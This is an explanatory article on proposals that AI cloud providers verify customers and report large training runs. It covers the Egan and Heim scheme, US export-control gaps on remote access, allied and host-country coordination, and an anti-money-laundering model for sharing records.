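# Proposals for allied and host countries to identify AI cloud customers and report large training runs

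## What a compute provider can know about its customers, and why the country matters

Know-your-customer proposals for AI computing would require companies that rent out AI chips to verify their customers' identities, keep records, and tell a government when a customer trains a very large AI model. The name comes from banking, where such duties are decades old. Since 2023, researchers and officials have proposed these duties for the United States. They have also proposed that American allies and other countries with large data centres impose matching duties on their own operators. As of December 2026, no group of countries had agreed on a shared scheme.

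Training a leading AI model takes thousands to tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Most developers rent this computing power from a compute provider, a company that rents out chips and data-centre capacity, rather than build their own data centres. Renting raw computing power over a network is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are large providers, and CoreWeave and Lambda are smaller ones. Some companies, such as Meta, run big data centres mainly for their own use. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), an early and detailed US proposal, left open the option of covering this in-house capacity too, because a rule that applied only to rentals would miss developers that own their chips.

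### What providers see

Providers already hold much of the data such a scheme would need, because they use it to bill customers and keep the machines running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) examines which providers collect which data, based on the privacy policies of large and small providers and six interviews with commercial ones.

| Kind of data | Examples | Do providers hold it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
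|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Often, with false details |
| Billing records | Chip type, number of machines, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster data | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, at a cost in speed |
| Machine data | How hard each chip is working | Some do | Partly, at a cost in speed |
| Content of the work | Code, training data, model settings | No, by design | Does not arise |

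Records of who bought computing are easier to fake than records of how much was bought, which is awkward for regulators.

It is even harder for a provider to know what a customer uses the chips for. A customer can declare a purpose, but Egan and Heim noted that a provider will struggle to verify it. Privacy is part of what providers sell, and some offer "confidential computing", in which the hardware prevents the provider from reading the customer's data. A government could order providers to inspect the data anyway, but Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that compelling access to encrypted customer data, or ordering providers to build the means of decrypting it, would raise serious problems under the US Constitution's protections for speech and against unreasonable searches. Most proposals therefore rely on what a provider can observe without seeing the customer's data.

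Training looks different from everyday use, even from the outside. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a submission to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, lists the signs. During training, a large number of chips in one cluster exchange a lot of data in sync and send little outside it. A model answering the public's questions sends a constant stream of replies to many internet addresses, and its load may dip at night.

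It is less clear how reliably software can detect these signs. On a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, classifiers distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. *Governing Through the Cloud* gives good reasons to discount results like this. The researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, and one error in twenty may be too many when a false alarm goes to a regulator. A customer who wants to avoid detection will also alter these signs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use, and that accuracy drops when a customer spreads the training over several providers.

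### Checking, reporting and refusing

Policy debates often run three duties together under the label "KYC".

To verify a customer's identity, a provider collects company papers, checks them against public registers and traces the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. The provider can finish this before the customer uses any chips, but it learns nothing about what the customer will train. Customers who evade the check usually do so through shell companies or resellers. A provider that rents to a reseller knows only the reseller's identity.

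A training-run report notifies a government that a customer is training, or is about to train, a model above a set amount of computation. The provider has to measure the size of the job, and even a legitimate customer can trigger a report. *Governing Through the Cloud* treats this reporting as an exception to the normal practice, in which providers keep their records to themselves and hand them over only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant.

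Before a provider can refuse service, someone must decide who may not buy or what a customer must prove first. Refusal is technically the easiest of the duties, since providers close accounts all the time. It also makes renting attractive to regulators, because a provider can cut off a rented chip at any time, whereas a government cannot recall a chip after export, as Egan and Heim pointed out. But a refused customer can go to another provider or another country, and the refusal achieves little if nobody there asks the same questions.

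A law can impose any one of these duties without the others. For example, a country might require identity checks but no reports of training runs, or it might require reports of every large run but have no power to stop one.

### From chip-hours to the size of a training run

Regulators measure a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that it takes. A provider can estimate that total from its invoices. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the formula:

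total FLOP = peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilisation × seconds of use × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of the chip's top speed that the customer achieves. It is well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

Take a customer who rents 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 30 days. Each chip can do about 10^15 FLOP per second, 30 days are 2,592,000 seconds, and a common assumption for utilisation is 40 per cent:

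10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

The invoice for this rental would show 7.2 million chip-hours and come to $36 million at the price of $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Egan calculated that a run of that size would take 48,000 H100s for 60 days and cost at least $350 million, and they thought providers would likely notice it.

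The weak point in this estimate is utilisation, which an invoice does not show. Some providers measure it, but others would have to assume a figure. If the provider in the example assumed 34 per cent, the value used in one of the calculations in *Governing Through the Cloud*, the estimate for the same rental would fall to 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, below a 10^25 threshold. The total is also only an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model, because the customer may have used those chip-hours to train a dozen small models or to serve an existing model to the public.

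Export law uses a different measure, total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 doing about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of roughly 16,000. Adding up the TPP of all the chips gives the capacity of a data centre, or of the part that one customer rents. TPP is to FLOP roughly what kilowatts are to kilowatt-hours. The 10,000 chips in the example have a TPP of about 160 million whether the customer keeps them for an hour or a year, while the FLOP total grows with every hour of use.

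A capacity limit at the level of the US remote-access rule of November 2026 covers many customers who would never come near a reporting threshold for training runs. The rule applies above 12,000,000 TPP, or about 750 H100s, according to the law firm Wiley (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26.

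Capacity also helps providers detect structuring, which means splitting an activity into parts so that each stays below a reporting threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model for three weeks with one provider, then moves the partly trained model to a second provider and later to a third. The total at each provider stays below the threshold, but each can see that the customer is using chips at the rate of a very large training run. *Governing Through the Cloud* therefore recommends that providers record the rate of compute use as well as the total.

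### The gap in US export law

US export controls developed around things that cross borders, such as machines, copies of programs and technical instructions. In October 2008 an enquirer asked BIS whether the controls also applied to cloud computing, then a new business. BIS (2009) answered that providing computational capacity was not subject to the export rules, because the provider ships or transmits nothing to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

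Under the opinion, sending the customer controlled software or manuals would still be an export. A provider also needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or on missiles in certain countries. "Knowledge" in these rules includes awareness of a high probability. But the enquirer had described a business in which the provider could not see what application the customer was running, and such a provider will seldom know that its service would assist weapons work. Some computers had left the United States on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria would not use them, remotely or in person. BIS decided that this existing condition did not bind a cloud service that draws on many machines at once, where nobody can tell which machine a given user has reached.

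BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to programs that foreign customers use on a US server without downloading them. In a legal commentary, DeButts (2014) counted it as the agency's third opinion on cloud services.

None of this attracted much notice until the United States began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that a further rule in November 2023 required a licence to export advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even for delivery to a site in another country. The export rules did not stop such a company from renting the same chips at that site.

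Chinese institutions have used cloud services to access chips that US rules barred them from buying directly. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026), a commentary in *Issues in Science and Technology*, cites Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government and used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon Web Services. Reuters journalists discovered this in Chinese procurement documents. The commentary does not give the number of chips or hours, so the case is not evidence that anyone trained a large model this way. It does show that the US government learned of such rentals through press reports based on the buyer's documents, because no binding rule required cloud providers to verify their customers or share what they knew. An identity check that reached the real user would have revealed the rental earlier, but preventing it would have required a duty to refuse the customer.

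In May 2025, BIS warned that Americans who help train AI models may need a licence if they know the work supports weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in an arms-embargoed country. But Avellar and Grunewald wrote that, as of July 2026, the export rules still did not regulate cloud access directly. The rule of November 2026 narrows the 2009 position but, in Wiley's reading, does not entirely overturn it.

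### Two ways to cover a data centre abroad

Remote access, the use of chips over a network from somewhere else, can involve several countries in one rental. For example, a Chinese company might rent American-designed chips from a Singaporean operator whose data centre is in Malaysia. Malaysia is the host country, regardless of who owns the building or rents the capacity. If the United States wants someone to check that customer, it can extend its own law abroad or persuade Malaysia or Singapore to legislate.

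A law that applies across borders can cover data centres according to which company runs them or which chips they use. The first approach would bind American providers in their overseas data centres as well as at home. It would not cover the Singaporean operator, or foreign sites that an American provider had sold to a local owner, a response that Heim and Egan expected if the United States acted alone. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, takes the second approach. It covers data centres "wherever located" that use controlled chips to supply significant computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. This includes the operator in Malaysia, but not a data centre whose chips were all designed and made without US technology. The rule also applies to smuggled chips, but regulators cannot see where they are. Even for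 chips that were not smuggled, Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the United States can track those in foreign hands without formal cooperation from the governments concerned, since it would need company records and perhaps on-site inspections.

In a parallel national scheme, each country passes its own law requiring its operators to identify their customers and report large training runs, and the requirements match across countries. The host government has the authority to demand records and send inspectors, wherever the chips came from. The scheme does not cover data centres in countries that have not joined, and a customer with something to hide would go there. A customer can also avoid being reported by splitting a training run between two member countries, unless the two compare records.

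It is hard to say how much computing power each approach would leave out, because the available count is old and does not measure AI capacity. Heim and Egan cited a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, which they considered enough for a large training run. American technology companies owned the majority, so by that estimate a US law that followed the company would have reached most large sites, at least at first. But the estimate covers data centres of every kind, only a minority of which held AI chips, and it does not show how much AI capacity was outside the United States. Ten megawatts is also a low threshold, since the 48,000 H100s in Heim and Egan's own example would draw more than 30 megawatts for the chips alone, at about 700 watts each. Nobody knew exactly how many sites had AI chips, and Heim and Egan expected customer checks to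 help governments find out where the largest training runs take place.

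## A US scheme that allies would copy: the Egan and Heim proposal of 2023

In October 2023, Egan and Heim published the first detailed plan for making compute providers check their largest customers and for persuading other countries to do the same. Egan was then at the Harvard Kennedy School and Heim at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They addressed the plan to the US government but expected an American scheme to lose its effect over time unless allies adopted matching rules.

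Microsoft had already called for customer checks for powerful AI, and in 2021 President Trump had ordered the Commerce Department to make IaaS providers verify the people who open accounts, to combat hacking. Egan and Heim proposed building on that order. Providers would run a light check on every customer and a much fuller one on the few who rented enough computing power to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable and potentially dangerous models of its time.

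### How the scheme would work

The full check would apply above a threshold in total FLOP. Egan and Heim proposed starting at the compute used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, a level only a handful of models would have reached. They cited an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so any company above the threshold could afford the paperwork. The threshold would miss some dangerous systems that need little compute, such as specialised models that help design toxic chemicals. Egan and Heim left those to other safeguards.

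Government and industry would review the threshold regularly. Egan and Heim wrote that the compute used in training was doubling every six to twelve months, which brings more developers above any fixed threshold. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, cites research that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves about every eight months as developers find more efficient methods. If both trends held from October 2023 to December 2026, the largest training runs would have grown between 9-fold and 80-fold, while a model as capable as GPT-4 would need about one twenty-seventh of the original compute. A threshold fixed in 2023 would by then cover many more companies and still miss new models as capable as GPT-4. Countries with matching schemes would also have to agree on each revision, or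 a developer could train in whichever country was slowest to update.

A customer above the threshold would give the provider proof of incorporation, a registered address and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. The provider would also record the names, dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers of key staff and beneficial owners. Egan and Heim used the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner, which is anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of a company or has substantial control over it. The provider would check these details against public registers at home and abroad, ask in general terms what the customer wanted the chips for, and investigate anyone the customer sublet them to. Egan and Heim thought most of this information would be easy to collect because companies already give it to their banks.

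Orders for thousands of chips usually involve negotiations with a sales team, so the provider can often run the checks before the work starts. For customers who buy more compute as they go, the provider would keep a running total, with warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. If a customer rented 10,000 H100s and ran them at 40 per cent utilisation, and the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, the provider would get the first warning on day 15 and the second on day 24, and the customer would cross the threshold on day 29. If the customer had not passed the checks by then, the provider would cut off access.

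Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less or far more compute than a frontier developer. They also noted that developers experiment before the main training run, so a customer's cumulative compute use can be two to four times what that run requires.

Crossing the threshold would not by itself lead to a report. Providers would report only those customers who matched a "high-risk" profile drawn up by the government. The suggested warning signs included:

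- a place on a US sanctions or export-control list
- owners, directors or board members with strong ties to a country of concern
- internet addresses in such a country, or large amounts of data going to or from it
- funding from an unclear source
- a request for much more compute than the leading models of the day require

The last sign would alert the government to an unusually large training run by anyone. But a well-known American company training a model of ordinary frontier size might pass every check without the government learning of it. President Biden's executive order of the same month would instead have providers report every foreign customer who trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. An ally that wanted to match the United States would have had to choose between the two approaches.

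Egan and Heim wanted BIS to require a licence for above-threshold compute only when the customer was on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions. If the checks revealed other risks, the government could add restrictions quickly. They opposed a general ban on Chinese customers because they thought it would reduce American providers' market share and encourage China to rely on its own chips or find compute elsewhere.

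A new unit in the Commerce Department would write the rules with industry and enforce them. It could order a provider to pause or stop serving a customer, and it would need to impose serious penalties for deliberate violations. Because there would be few customers, its staff could investigate suspected shell companies themselves.

Structuring would be harder to deal with, since each provider sees only its own customers. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information, but American antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, so they asked for official guidance on what the law allows. They also suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

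### Why the plan needed other countries

American companies dominated cloud computing in 2023, so Egan and Heim thought that even a domestic scheme would have effects around the world. They worried that, in the longer term, customers who cared a lot about privacy would move to countries with lighter rules and American providers would become less attractive. The United States could eventually lose some of its lead in computing and AI.

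They therefore recommended that the State and Commerce Departments seek an "aligned" scheme with partners, starting with those with the most data centres. European countries hosted about a quarter of the world's data centres, and Japan had some of the leading supercomputers. A wider group of like-minded countries would add momentum. Egan and Heim described each partner's position and possible response.

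| Partner | Position in 2023 | Likely response, according to Egan and Heim |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Negotiating the AI Act; the draft required risk assessments for foundation models but set no duties based on compute | Reluctant to discuss further rules, so the US should stress the low cost |
| Japan | Worked with the US to limit China's access to chip technology; saw no need yet for more AI regulation | More interested in national security than in public safety |
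| United Kingdom | Wary of burdens on business, but studying how to use compute in governing AI | Very sensitive to the cost of regulation |
| Canada | Had a bill before Parliament that called for human oversight of high-impact AI systems | Could use customer checks to support that oversight |
| Australia | Had consulted the public on AI rules; a small market that wanted to stay consistent with rules abroad | None stated, though the wish for consistency would favour joining a common scheme |

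Egan and Heim also mentioned the Netherlands, which had followed the United States in restricting exports of chip-making equipment to China. They hoped Microsoft would help make the case in Britain, since the company already supported customer checks and operated there.

The United States could ultimately enforce the scheme by threatening to withhold chips from countries and companies that did not follow it. Egan and Heim wanted the United States to try diplomacy first, because they thought the scheme would work best if partners joined out of goodwill and shared purpose. Later, the participating governments could set up a permanent body like the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering.

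This part of the plan is much less detailed than the domestic part. Egan and Heim did not say what law each partner should pass, whether every country would use the same threshold, or which government should be told when a British company rents chips in Japan from an American provider.

### Reporting to the customer's own government

*Governing Through the Cloud*, which Heim and Egan wrote with six co-authors in 2024, proposes solving that last problem by having the provider report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based. In the example, the American provider would report the British company to the British government. The United States would agree to this on condition that Britain shared some of the information with it.

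Egan and Heim proposed this because they expected direct reporting to Washington to conflict with privacy law. The European Court of Justice had already struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States. Foreign customers also had reasons to distrust a system that sent their details to the US government, which had used its surveillance powers in 2022 to demand access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Allies would have a reason to adopt the scheme if they received the reports about their own companies.

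The arrangement would work only as well as the ally's own checks. If a Chinese company set up a shell company in Britain, the provider would report to the British government, and the United States might learn nothing unless British officials identified the real owner. The arrangement also does little for the host country. In this example the chips are in Japan, which would receive no report.

*Governing Through the Cloud* also gives providers a larger role. Besides keeping records and cutting off customers who break the rules, they would protect models from theft and check what developers tell the government. Under Biden's order, American developers had to report their own large training runs, and nobody had a clear way to verify the figures. A provider could compare them with its billing data, but it could not confirm which training data a developer had used without looking at the developer's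 files. Confidential computing may eventually let developers prove such facts without showing the files.

These checks are weakest when the provider and the developer have close ties. Google trains models in its own data centres, while OpenAI had a partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon. Providers and developers both gain from rapid progress, which gives them a reason to collude on false reports. Egan and Heim suggested outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licences for providers.

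They were also less confident than Egan and Heim that countries would want to join. Most governments want to stop terrorist financing, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Some might use light rules to attract data centres, much as Ireland used low corporate taxes to attract multinationals. Others, including India, Japan and Britain, were planning more computing capacity of their own and might see less need for common rules.

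One answer would be a "club" in which members could buy advanced chips only if they adopted the scheme. This would turn Egan and Heim's last resort into a permanent condition of trade. The authors warned that it could hurt the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its partners made the best chips.

### Later proposals asked allies for less

By 2025, Egan had shifted her emphasis from a common scheme to separate deals. In her CNAS report, she treats customer checks mainly as a condition for countries that want American chips. The United Arab Emirates would accept "robust" KYC requirements as part of its chip agreement, starting from the terms of a withdrawn US export framework. Brazil would get large chip exports only with measures to stop Chinese customers from remotely accessing frontier levels of compute, and the United States would offer cooperation in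 areas such as agriculture in return. Egan did not specify whether Brazil would have to pass a law or its data centres could accept the conditions by contract.

She did not ask Australia or the United Kingdom, which she saw as possible partners in building frontier data centres, for a customer-check law. She still wanted common standards for data-centre security, through bodies such as the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), to make it harder for adversaries to exploit the country with the weakest rules. Her examples were physical security, the chip supply chain and the use of data across borders.

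Other recent proposals rely on American law. In a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip exporters investigate buyers and their hidden owners, and that private auditors check that the exporters have done so properly. Auditors could also examine how much computing capacity a cloud provider supplies to each customer. Avellar and Grunewald think governments could introduce such methods in about a year, although the United States has no system for accrediting the auditors. Host countries would not need new laws, because US export rules would impose the duties. The same methods could later help monitor an international agreement.

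*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also starts from US legislation, the Remote Access Security Act. The bill had passed the House of Representatives and would bring remote access under export controls. If it became law, Tan would require strict customer checks for companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and an audit when a customer passed a compute threshold. The commentary in *Issues in Science and Technology* calls for a US verification and reporting regime and makes no proposals for allies.

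Proposals designed for a treaty would require much more. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments or an international regulator require large providers to identify every customer above a compute threshold, log their use and report suspicious activity. Providers would have to refuse anyone they could not verify, and inspectors would examine the providers' customer records, usage logs and system settings. Each country would therefore need a new law, as well as its own inspectors unless an international body carried out the inspections. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) includes Egan and Heim's scheme among the ways to verify a treaty, and notes that all such methods depend on compute providers cooperating.

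US policy has followed the bilateral approach. The law firm Morgan Lewis wrote in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) that the Trump administration was applying many of the withdrawn framework's customer checks country by country or deal by deal.

### Can the United States act without its allies?

The best available count suggests that regulating American companies alone would cover much of the world's AI data-centre capacity but leave large gaps. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. They used each project's value as a rough measure of its computing capacity.

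| Who operates the projects | Share of total value | Share of value of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| US companies | 48% | 56% |
| Companies from the host country | 11% | 19% |
| Chinese companies | 5% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 36% | 25% |

Richardson and colleagues also cite an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies run 48 per cent of the capacity elsewhere, US law could reach about 76 per cent of the world's capacity, based on either where it is or who operates it. The true figure could be higher, because some of the unidentified operators are probably American.

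This number may be unreliable because the data stop in the third quarter of 2024 and probably understate Chinese capacity. The researchers also counted companies such as Equinix, which largely leases out space and power and may not know who is using the chips. Legal reach also does not guarantee control, because a host government can make its own claim over the same data centre and the outcome may depend on whether the company cooperates.

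Market share is also a poor guide to evasion, because a developer needs only one suitable data centre. In December 2025, the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to Tan. At about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second each and 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 86 days. A Japanese law of the kind Egan and Heim wanted would have covered this deal, which a law limited to American providers would have missed.

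The United States has since tried to close this gap by regulating the chips instead of the provider, which it can do without a foreign parliament's consent. The rule of November 2026 covers remote access and also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

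The proposal may still need goodwill from host countries. Tan expected them to object to the lost revenue and to American authority over data centres on their soil. Allies had similar worries about the milder US draft rule of 2024, which an article in Lawfare said could raise concerns about privacy and the reach of American law. A parallel national scheme would avoid the complaint about foreign authority but not the one about lost revenue.

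### Would customers leave?

Egan and Heim's main argument for involving allies was that customers would otherwise take their business outside the United States. There is little direct evidence for or against this because American providers had no binding duty to verify customers, so customers had no such rule to avoid.

Before the November rule, Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips inside the United States, but most of the known cases are elsewhere. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest models in data centres in Southeast Asia. Tan thinks they probably preferred other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home. If so, some customers were avoiding American scrutiny even before a KYC duty existed. But he also says little is known about Chinese rentals in the United States, and price or the supply of chips may explain the choice just as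 well.

Most developers would have less reason to leave. A company with nothing to hide could pass the identity check by sending documents it already has. To move, it would have to find thousands of chips in one well-connected cluster, and customers in Southeast Asia often reserve capacity for five to seven years at a time. The argument is therefore more convincing for a small group of customers. Some want to avoid the US government, and they are the ones it is most important for the scheme to find. Others, such as foreign public bodies, do not want the US government to have their data.

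Allied schemes would help only if they covered the countries where Chinese customers rent chips. Of the countries that Egan and Heim named in 2023, only Japan appears in Tan's examples of Chinese rentals. If Japan had introduced checks, Tencent could have looked to rent in Indonesia instead, where the Shanghai start-up INF Tech was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Data centres might also respond by buying different chips. Tan reports the concern that the cost of vetting customers could push foreign operators towards Chinese suppliers, although he notes that China had few AI chips to export in the near term. Egan was more confident in 2025. She argued that China could not meet its own demand, so Gulf states could not buy the quantities they wanted elsewhere. Both expected the American advantage to shrink, which would weaken the threat to withhold chips on which Egan and Heim's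 plan ultimately rested.

### The market in 2026

Egan and Heim expected their scheme to impose little burden because it would affect "a small number of customers for a small number of US compute providers". They had in mind companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia, which have large legal departments and had mostly made public commitments on AI safety.

That description no longer fits the market. The providers in the Tencent and INF Tech cases were in Japan and Indonesia. A smaller company that specialises in renting out AI chips may have enough of them for a very large training run but lack Microsoft's compliance staff. It may also depend on a few big customers, so refusing one would be costly.

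State-backed operators raise a different problem. Under the deal announced in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates would reportedly import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and a fifth of them, or 100,000 a year, would go to G42, an Emirati AI company. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation, according to *Governing Through the Cloud*, and the chips in the deal are newer and faster. If the Emirates adopted a parallel national scheme, G42 would report its customers to a government whose national security adviser is G42's own chairman. *Governing Through the Cloud* discusses the risk of collusion between providers and developers, but here the regulator would also have an interest in the provider's success.

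The assumption about customers has held up better, at least for the very largest training runs. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would need about 18 months to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, and Tan considers them far too few to train a new frontier model. But they could reach 10^25 FLOP in eight weeks, which puts INF Tech in the middle range where Egan and Heim expected few customers. A threshold of 10^26 would affect few companies and probably leave INF Tech out, while a threshold of 10^25 could include it. That would also require Indonesia, which Egan and Heim did not name as a partner, to make its data centres check their customers.

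## An international body on the model of anti-money-laundering rules, and how information would be shared

Egan and Heim hoped for an eventual permanent organisation for compute, modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). More than 200 countries and territories have committed to FATF's standards against money laundering, even though it passes no laws and supervises no banks. Because FATF does not rest on a treaty, it is an appealing model for governments that want matching rules for compute providers without years of negotiations.

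### How FATF and the Egmont Group work

According to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the G7 leaders and the president of the European Commission set it up in July 1989 as part of their response to the drug trade, and invited eight other countries to join. FATF soon issued 40 recommendations, which it has revised several times. They set out what governments should require of banks and some other businesses, such as identifying customers and their beneficial owners, keeping records and reporting suspicious transactions. Each country then writes these duties into its own law. In the United States, most of them fall under the Bank Secrecy Act, which the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) enforces.

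FATF and nine regional bodies assess whether each country has the required laws and whether they work in practice. FATF can put countries that fall short on one of two public lists. It monitors those on the "grey list" more closely while they fix their weaknesses. In October 2026, FATF took Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off this list, but kept Vietnam on it and warned the country about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

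The second list, for high-risk countries, contains only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. According to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and for extra checks on dealings with Myanmar. Egan and Heim wanted compute providers to treat any customer from a country on this list as high-risk. That would do little about the rentals by Chinese customers that worry US officials most, because China is not on the list and is a member of FATF.

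Countries share banks' reports by a separate route. Each country has a financial intelligence unit, an office that receives and analyses the reports. These units belong to the Egmont Group, which had 166 members in 2023 and has 186 according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Egmont Group looks ahead to more systematic information exchange*.

The Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025) are binding on members. A unit can send information unprompted or ask another unit for it. The requesting unit must be specific, give a reason and ask only for what the case requires. The other unit should give at least an interim answer within 30 business days, and should be able to search its own country's records on the requesting unit's behalf. It cannot refuse on grounds of bank secrecy, but it may refuse if the requesting unit cannot protect the information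 or does not cooperate in return. The requesting unit may use what it receives only for the agreed purpose and needs the sender's consent to pass it on.

### Costs and results in banking

Financial institutions worldwide spent an estimated $274.1 billion to comply with financial-crime rules in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States, according to figures that Egan and Heim cite. The 2024 US federal budget set aside another $229 million for FinCEN. A compute scheme should cost far less, because full checks would apply to far fewer customers.

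From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, and few banks complied. Then the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting rose sharply across the industry. Customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so people spread their money over several days or accounts. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime in the US even if the money was legally obtained. A compute law could likewise make it an offence to split a training run to avoid a report. Penalties for banks have also grown. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites a $1.3 billion fine that the US Treasury imposed on TD Bank in 2024 for failures in its customer checks.

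Many countries have passed the laws that FATF asks for but don't apply them effectively. A review by FATF (2022) found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But of the 120 countries with completed assessments, 97 per cent had low or moderate ratings for how well their private sector prevented money laundering. Only 10 per cent supervised businesses effectively. About half had adequate laws on beneficial ownership, but just 9 per cent applied them with substantial success.

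Large multinational banks did better than small institutions, which suggests that smaller chip-rental companies would be the weak points of a compute scheme too.

### Applying the model to computing

Egan and Heim suggested that a compute body could share risk information and align standards, but they did not specify which records governments would exchange. Much of that detail could come from the Egmont rules.

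| | Banking | A possible equivalent for computing |
|---|---|---|
| Who collects the information | The bank | The compute provider |
| Who receives it | The financial intelligence unit | A national compute office in the host country |
| What the record contains | Names, accounts, amounts, reason for suspicion | Customer, beneficial owners, site, number and type of chips, dates, estimated FLOP |
| What triggers a report | Suspicion, or a large cash transaction | A high-risk customer, or compute use above a set level |
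| When it goes abroad | On request, or when a unit chooses to share it | The same, plus routine comparison of large customers |
| Limits on use | The agreed purpose only; consent needed to pass it on | The same, with a ban on commercial use |

In this design, the host country's office receives the report first because it has authority over the site. *Governing Through the Cloud* instead proposes sending the report to the customer's own government. Both governments could receive it if the host country's office forwarded it to its counterpart in the customer's home country.

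Egmont requests start from a suspicion, and a training run split between two countries gives neither office a reason for suspicion. A general request for every customer with more than 10,000 chips would break the Egmont rule against overly broad queries. The offices would therefore need to agree in advance to compare certain records regularly, as in the table. The Money Laundering Bulletin reports that the Egmont Group's next strategic plan could also require financial intelligence units to exchange information more systematically.

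Limits on how governments use the shared information would have to be stricter than in banking. A record of who is training what, where and on how many chips is valuable to competitors, and some governments own or promote AI companies. An office could withhold records from a country that passes them to a favoured company, since the Egmont rules already allow refusal when the recipient cannot protect the information. Data-protection law, especially in the European Union, would also restrict what offices could share about named owners.

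### A training run split between two countries

Suppose countries A and B both require a training-run report at 10^26 FLOP. A developer sets up one company in each country, and each company rents 25,000 H100s for 60 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, each provider would calculate:

25,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5,184,000 ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about half the threshold, so neither provider has to report. Together the two companies have used 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

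Warnings at the levels Egan and Heim proposed would come too late. Each provider would get its first warning, at 50 per cent of the threshold, on day 58, the same day the combined run crosses it. If the developer split the work equally among three countries, no provider would get a warning. Capacity is a much earlier signal. The 25,000 chips at each site have a TPP of about 400 million, more than 30 times the level at which the US remote-access rule of November 2026 applies. If the two offices compared every customer above that level, both companies would be on their lists from the first day.

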